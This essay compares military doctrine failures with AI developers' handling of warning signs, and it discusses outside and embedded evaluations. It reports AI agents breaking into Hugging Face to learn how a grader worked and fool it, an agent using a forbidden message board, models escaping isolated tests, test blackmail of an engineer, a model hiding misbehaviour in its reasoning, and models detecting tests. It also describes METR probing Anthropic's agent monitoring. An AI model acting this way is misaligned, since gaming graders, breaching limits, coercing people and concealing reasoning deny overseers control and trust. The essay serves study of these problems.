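Outside evaluators don't depend on a developer for promotion, but they usually see much less than its employees do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' claims about safety and security. It notes that consumer products and company accounts get more rigorous outside scrutiny.

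Developers may also ignore what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

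The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because the study counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded. Even so, without a public link, neither the evaluator nor anyone else outside the company can tell whether the warning had any effect.

Embedded assessments give evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update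 on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe two longer-term arrangements that followed that autumn.

| Evaluators | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Three people on site for six days, mostly to study the events of 7 to 13 July | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the outline of the scope and terms |
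| METR at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Six people with access like that of employees | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Each works within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Even the right to make narrow redactions can matter a great deal, as it did in METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The investigators at OpenAI did this, stating that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report said so.

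OpenAI had first said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. During their visit, Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. A developer that believed the first explanation might have focused on hiding the answers better. The investigators took no payment. They could not question the model that drove the attack, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

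OpenAI had also agreed a scope with them that left out the earlier incidents during training and its own investigation process, so nobody has published an independent account of why the May warning did not reach the people who needed it in July.

The new arrangements could cover such questions, but both companies entered into them voluntarily. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on the developer. An Illinois bill, SB 315, would partly achieve this by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, though they would still choose the auditor. METR has a more modest proposal, according to The Decoder. It wants companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. With such a log, the team that dealt with OpenAI's outage in July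 could have looked up what another team had seen in May.

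## Which warning signs came first, and where the comparison with armies breaks down

An OpenAI team saw an agent use a forbidden message board more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People also noticed a warning sign before most of the earlier failures, in armies and in AI. The table gives one sign for each case, including some where the organisation revised its practice in time and one where the practice has lasted.

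| Case | Sign | Who saw it | Time from sign to failure or revision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European armies, 1904–1914 | Firepower stopped massed infantry in Manchuria | Foreign observers | 9 years to failure | Senior officers credited courage and kept their plans |
| German defence, 1915–1916 | A captured French plan for a thinner front line | Staff officers | Up to 2 years to revision | No change until a new high command took over |
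| Nivelle's offensive, 1917 | Reports of a new German defence | French high command | Under 5 months to failure | Nivelle kept his plan |
| French army, 1939–1940 | The speed of Germany's victory in Poland | French observers | 8 months to failure | The high command blamed the Poles |
| German army, 1939–1940 | Faults in its own units during an easy victory | Its own commanders | About a month to first findings | Retraining over the winter |
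| Bomber Command, 1940–1941 | Photographs showed little damage | Photograph interpreters | 8 months to the Butt Report | Planners doubled the error they assumed |
| US torpedo, 1941–1943 | Depth tests, then unexplained misses | Test station, submarine captains | 2 years to full repair | The Navy's weapons bureau blamed the captains |
| Israeli armour, 1972–1973 | The Sagger missile appeared in Vietnam | A team in the Armored Corps | Up to 21 months to failure | The corps did not tell its crews |
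| US Army in Iraq, 2003–2006 | Irregular fighters attacked the invasion force | Field commanders | 3 years to revision | Slow adaptation |
| RLHF, from 2017 | A simulated robot hand fooled its raters | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers | Still in use in 2026 | Developers added other methods |
| Recognition of tests, 2024–2026 | A model remarked that it might be in a test | Its testers | About 2 years until an evaluator declined to judge a model | More realistic tests |
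| Safety training on conversations, 2025 | Models blackmailed an engineer in a test | Anthropic researchers | A few model releases to revision | New training material |
| Written reasoning, 2025–2026 | A penalised model hid its misbehaviour | Baker and colleagues | About 18 months until Google reported the same effect | Google corrected its training |
| METR's task suite, 2026 | Few tasks remained too hard for leading models | METR | About a month to near saturation | Longer and more open-ended tasks |
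| Cyber ranges, 2026 | A model beat the weakly defended range | UK AI Security Institute | Under 8 months until models beat the hardest | OpenAI rated its models "Critical" |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Tests could barely rule out a research threshold | Anthropic | 2 weeks to revision | A new policy without the promise |
| OpenAI's isolated tests, 2026 | An agent used a forbidden message board | One OpenAI team | Over 6 weeks to failure | The warning did not reach those who restarted the tests |
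| Anthropic's isolated tests, 2026 | Records of models reaching real systems | Nobody at first | 3 to 7 months to discovery | A halt to cybersecurity tests |

In most of these cases, someone close to the work saw the warning sign, but that person rarely had the authority to change the practice. The delays in AI look shorter, partly because most of the AI cases began in 2024 or later, too recently for a warning to have been ignored for nine years. Some of the delays end in a failure and others in a revision of the practice, so an average would mean little.

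### The kinds of sign that recur

Several warning signs came from smaller or more distant conflicts, such as Manchuria in 1904, Poland in 1939 or Vietnam in 1972. The closest equivalent in AI is an experiment on a weaker model or an easier test. Such evidence comes early, but it always differs somehow from the case that matters, so people who dislike the lesson can find a reason to dismiss it. According to the Modern War Institute essay on Manchuria, British traditionalists brought back the cavalry lance in 1907, two years after the war there ended. That looks foolish now, but the essay also describes a current dispute that is harder to settle. Drones have caused 70% of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, yet opinions range from the view that they change everything to the view that they are already obsolete. AI developers have an advantage over armies because they can repeat a small experiment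 on a larger model, whereas no army could refight the war in Manchuria with the forces of 1914.

Sometimes the warning sign was that the evidence came from the people being judged. Bomber Command relied on its crews' reports in 1940, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own researchers in February 2026. An outsider can spot this weakness before anything goes wrong. But it is very common and does not always lead to error. German commanders, for example, criticised their own units freely after the Polish campaign.

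If everything passes a test, either everything tested is good or the test is too easy. American torpedoes passed their peacetime trials before 1941 because the Navy counted a run beneath the target as a success, and the Navy took the results as proof that the torpedo worked. Models came close to the top of METR's task suite in early 2026 because they had improved, and METR took the high scores as a reason to build harder tests.

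Another warning sign, a growing number of exceptions that people explain one at a time, is harder to notice. A photograph of woods near Essen in 1940, a missed shot in the Pacific in 1941 and an outage at OpenAI in July 2026 each had a plausible explanation. Nobody sees such explanations accumulating unless someone keeps a list. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers investigate odd model behaviour systematically rather than simply file it under a known risk. They also want companies to record staff's safety objections and answer them in writing. Both measures would help produce such a list.

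People who have to use a practice often complain before it fails. American submarine captains complained from 1941, and many senior French officers found their army's rules too rigid in the 1930s. But people also complain about good practices. One RAF headquarters objected to night cameras in 1941 because crews would see them as spies, although the cameras were the best check the RAF had. A complaint is therefore a reason to examine a practice, but the people who complain may be wrong about the cause.

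### Signals, noise and hindsight

All these signs are easier to see in a table than they were at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter explained why in her 1962 study of Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. She distinguished signals, the evidence that points to what an enemy will do, from noise, the mass of evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her conclusion that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy, but failed to anticipate the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant" material.

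Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages, but only a few officials saw them, and only briefly. Each assumed the others would draw the same conclusions. Washington was also receiving a vast number of reports about the war in Europe. Washington had gone on alert on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October without an attack, so another alarm in December was less convincing. The last estimates before the attack listed British and Dutch targets but not Pearl Harbor.

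Anthropic's July 2026 review found about one incident in every 47,000 test runs, which gives a rough idea of the noise in AI testing. Someone reading a sample of those runs would probably have missed the incidents. But searching all of the runs took only two days, which suggests that noise is less of an obstacle when software can go through the records. It is harder to decide what the software should search for.

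The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) doubts that any reorganisation can solve the problem. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he argues that the evidence is ambiguous, that reforms decay, and that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Leaders are more likely to do this after a false alarm. The Israeli command thought an Arab attack more probable in May 1973 than it did that October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers.

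Betts and Gwertzman's interview *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'* discusses a man's attempt to blow up an airliner over the United States on Christmas Day 2009. Betts says that the clues about this man looked obvious in hindsight, but that officials had similar fragments about many other people. The agencies would have needed far more staff to follow up all of them, and much of the effort would have been wasted. People would then have grown tired of the waste until the next disaster. He adds that vigilance had already relaxed during eight years with a good record.

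Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, disputes Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor. According to Burkett's (2017) review of his book, Dahl thinks the United States had few useful signals to pick out because it had failed to collect intelligence specific enough to act on. He finds the same shortage before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Betts, in *Surprise Attack*, instead blames political leaders' disbelief.

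The AI cases fit both explanations. In May 2026, OpenAI had specific information that did not reach the right people, which is close to Wohlstetter's account. Before Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, developers had general reasons to worry about models that act as agents but little evidence of what those models would do. Dahl's remedy of collecting more specific evidence would have helped then, and the tests provided that evidence.

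An organisation can also wait too long for better evidence. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war that the idea of an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. Wohlstetter had reached a similar view, writing that "our plans must work without" certainty. Anthropic followed this principle in May 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

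### What a sign is worth

People who look back at a failure rarely count how often the same warning sign appeared and the practice kept working. In a story Betts cites, a man who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950 recalled that colleagues had predicted war year after year. He had denied it every time and been wrong only twice, although those two misses were the world wars. His colleagues' predictions were a poor guide to whether war would come in a given year.

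A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the false alarms. Suppose that a fifth of safety practices fail at the next model generation. A certain sign appears before 80% of the failures, but also before 30% of the cases in which the practice lasts. For 100 practices, the numbers would be:

| | Practice fails | Practice lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 16 | 24 | 40 |
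| No sign | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 40 practices with the sign, 16 fail, so seeing it raises the chance of failure from 20% to 40%. A practice with the sign is still more likely to last than to fail. If the sign does not appear, the chance of failure falls to 4 in 60, or about 7%.

The result depends heavily on the 30% figure. If the sign came before only 10% of the practices that lasted, it would raise the chance of failure to 67%. If it came before 60% of them, the chance would be only 25%, and the sign would hardly be worth watching for.

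A second sign with the same record would raise the chance from 40% to 64% only if the two were independent, and often they are not. In 1940, intelligence reports from Germany seemed to confirm the bomber crews' claims, and both were wrong.

A 40% chance of failure can still justify action, depending on the costs. If a thorough check would prevent the failure, the check is worth making after a warning sign when the failure would cost more than two and a half times as much as the check. Without the sign, the failure would have to cost more than 15 times as much. Before 1941, firing a few live torpedoes at a cliff would have been worthwhile with or without the sign. Abandoning a whole training method is far more expensive, so a developer would want stronger evidence first.

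Nobody has the data to replace these invented figures. The cases in the table cannot provide a real figure for the 80%, because historians and companies looked for signs in most of them only after something had gone wrong. The cases are even less useful for the 30%, because they include few practices that lasted. One is RLHF, which developers still use, although a cautious observer of the robot hand in 2017 might have predicted an early end for it.

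To get real figures, researchers would have to list every safety practice in use before a new model generation, including those nobody expects to fail, and define the warning signs and what counts as failure in advance. Someone who did not know the outcome would then record which signs had appeared, and the researchers would follow all the practices for the same length of time. Repeating this over several generations and developers would give the share of practices that fail and the share of false alarms. Historians could do the same for doctrines that survived a war, such as AirLand Battle in 1991.

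Dahl made a start by studying successes as well as failures. His book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. Burkett contrasts Dahl's approach with *Constructing Cassandra*, in which Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn blame the CIA's failures on its culture. They set aside the agency's many successes as "nonevents", so they cannot explain why the same culture did not prevent those successes.

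Successful warnings would complicate the count because they can prevent what they predict. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost the element of surprise, the prediction looks false. Similarly, a developer may see a sign and replace a practice that would otherwise have failed. Researchers would need a separate category for practices revised in time and have to judge what might have happened without the revision. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) also rejects a simple division of warnings into successes and failures and proposes a new typology.

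### Howard's warning about military history

The lack of data makes it easy to rely too heavily on analogies with armies. Michael Howard warned against careless use of military analogies in a lecture published in 1962 as *The Use and Abuse of Military History*. He thought soldiers could ignore the lessons of the past or draw the wrong ones. Yet he saw a depressingly close analogy between the Austrian commanders who fought Napoleon in Italy in 1796 and 1797 and the British commanders in the desert in 1941 and 1942, because he thought both worried too much about security.

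Michael Howard advised students of military history to study it in width, depth and context, one of his most famous phrases according to Kitchen and Mitchell's *Michael Howard and the Historian's Craft* (2022). A student should follow warfare over a long period, examine single campaigns closely, and understand the societies that fought them. The comparison between armies and AI developers is weak on width because the AI record covers only a few years. It is stronger on depth, since a few incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, have detailed records.

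Political context is the hardest part of the comparison with armies. *Captain Professor Sir* describes a 1967 lecture in which Howard said that historians should judge fighting by the political purposes it serves. By that standard, the German army's skill at revising its tactics in 1917 and 1939 is a poor model, because Germany lost both wars. An AI developer could likewise become very good at passing its own tests without making its models safe.

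### Likenesses between armies and AI developers

Two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, devised a more practical check in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They wanted to slow down officials who see a resemblance and act on it. The political scientist Alexander George notes their emphatic warning against relying on a single historical analogy. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes how officials using the method first separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. They then list the similarities and differences between the two situations, and May advised further discussion unless they found at least three of each.

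Neustadt and May's best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared an American air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade him against the strike. They dropped less useful parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade.

Armies and AI developers have both kept using practices after evidence against those practices appeared, but how often this happens is unclear. People who draw lessons from the comparison also assume that measures that helped armies would help developers, which nobody has tested.

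The likenesses are fairly strong:

- Both prepare for conditions that they cannot fully reproduce in a test.
- Both get much of their evidence from people with a stake in the result.
- In both, people close to the work often notice a fault before anyone who can order a change.
- Past success makes it harder to argue for a new practice, as in Israel after 1967.

All four concern how people in large organisations handle evidence. Barkett and colleagues found much the same problems at NASA and Boeing, so they are not unique to the military. Military history adds long, well-documented examples of rival organisations that faced the same evidence and responded differently, as France and Germany did after the invasion of Poland.

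### Faster tests and daily feedback

Armies may wait decades for a real test of their doctrine. France went more than 21 years between the end of its war with Germany in 1918 and the German attack of May 1940. The leading AI developers release a major model every few months, so they can learn sooner that a practice has stopped working, but they have less time to replace it.

In this respect, AI developers are closer to the German army of 1916 and 1917, which rewrote its doctrine while fighting, than to a general staff at peace. Finkel's work on recovery from surprise is probably a better guide for them than Rosen's theory of peacetime innovation, in which change takes a generation of officers' careers.

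Unlike an army at peace, a developer also gets daily feedback from its deployed models. It can see how people use a model, where the model makes mistakes and how users get around its safeguards. But most of this feedback comes from ordinary work, in which a safe model and a dangerous one might behave alike. It therefore reveals common faults much better than rare and serious ones.

### Enemy, weapon or soldier

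Military doctrine treats the enemy, the army's weapons and its soldiers differently, but an AI model can resemble all three. The comparison with a weapon suits capability tests in which the model performs as well as it can. A torpedo did not run differently because someone was testing it, so engineers only had to find a measurement that did not share the torpedo's faults. Even here the comparison is limited because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, engineers could inspect a shuttle's seals and measure the erosion, while it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a fault.

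Alignment training is better compared to training a soldier, because both kinds of training shape behavior but may not prepare the trainee for a new situation. Anthropic's 2025 models, for example, had learned to behave well in conversation and then had to work as agents. But a developer has much more control than a drill sergeant, because it can run the same model thousands of times in the same situation, change its training and start again.

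Comparing a model to an enemy is useful when the model detects a test and behaves differently because of it, since the testers then have a problem like that of an army whose opponent hides its strength. But developers build their models and try to make them helpful, whereas an enemy is hostile from the start. The evidence that detecting a test changes a model's behaviour is also mixed. Lessons about deception in war therefore apply to some behaviour tests and monitoring, but would be a poor guide to an ordinary test of programming skill.

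### Companies, states and who bears the cost

An army with a bad doctrine eventually suffers for it in war. Commercial competition does not put the same pressure on an AI developer with bad safety practices, because its rivals are trying to sell better models, not to defeat those practices. A company might even gain by dropping an expensive practice that works, and the harm from a failure may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face in July 2026. Competition between developers is therefore less likely than war to correct a bad practice, unless customers, courts or governments make failures expensive for the developer.

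AI developers have one advantage over state services in that their staff can resign and speak publicly more easily than serving officers. But none of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old, and much of the expertise needed to judge their models is inside the companies.

Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new evidence would change a current presumption, which they call Alexander's Question. Barkett and colleagues suggest evidence that would bear on whether AI developers are drifting as NASA did, and a clear result either way would be more useful than another historical parallel. Policy revisions that follow new safety information and make thresholds stricter or more precise would suggest that developers are learning, while revisions that follow competitors' moves and become more permissive would suggest drift.

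### Help from AI, and failures without a second chance

No army had a weapon that could help rewrite its doctrine. In 2026, AI agents found training methods for known problems within two days, far faster than any general staff has worked. If this continues, the revision of safety practices could speed up along with model development, and the long delays in military history would be a poor guide to AI. But such agents would not have helped the US Navy in 1941 if they had relied on its faulty depth recorder, and they may not help a developer that is measuring the wrong thing.

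The comparison with armies is weakest for failures that might leave nobody able to learn from them. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the decisive failure to be one of these, while Christiano thinks developers can learn a lot from smaller failures first. Barkett and colleagues note that investigators could work out what had gone wrong after each of the three disasters they study, but that after a large enough AI failure, people might be unable to recover or clearly explain what happened.

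Some armies, such as Poland's in 1939, had no chance to correct their doctrine, although other armies could still study their defeat. The best-known examples of recovery, such as Israel's in 1973, come from countries that survived long enough to recover, so they make quick correction look more dependable than it is. Howard could rank quick correction above being right beforehand because an army can often lose a battle and fight another. That ranking no longer holds where a developer might have no second attempt, because its safety practices would have to work the first time.
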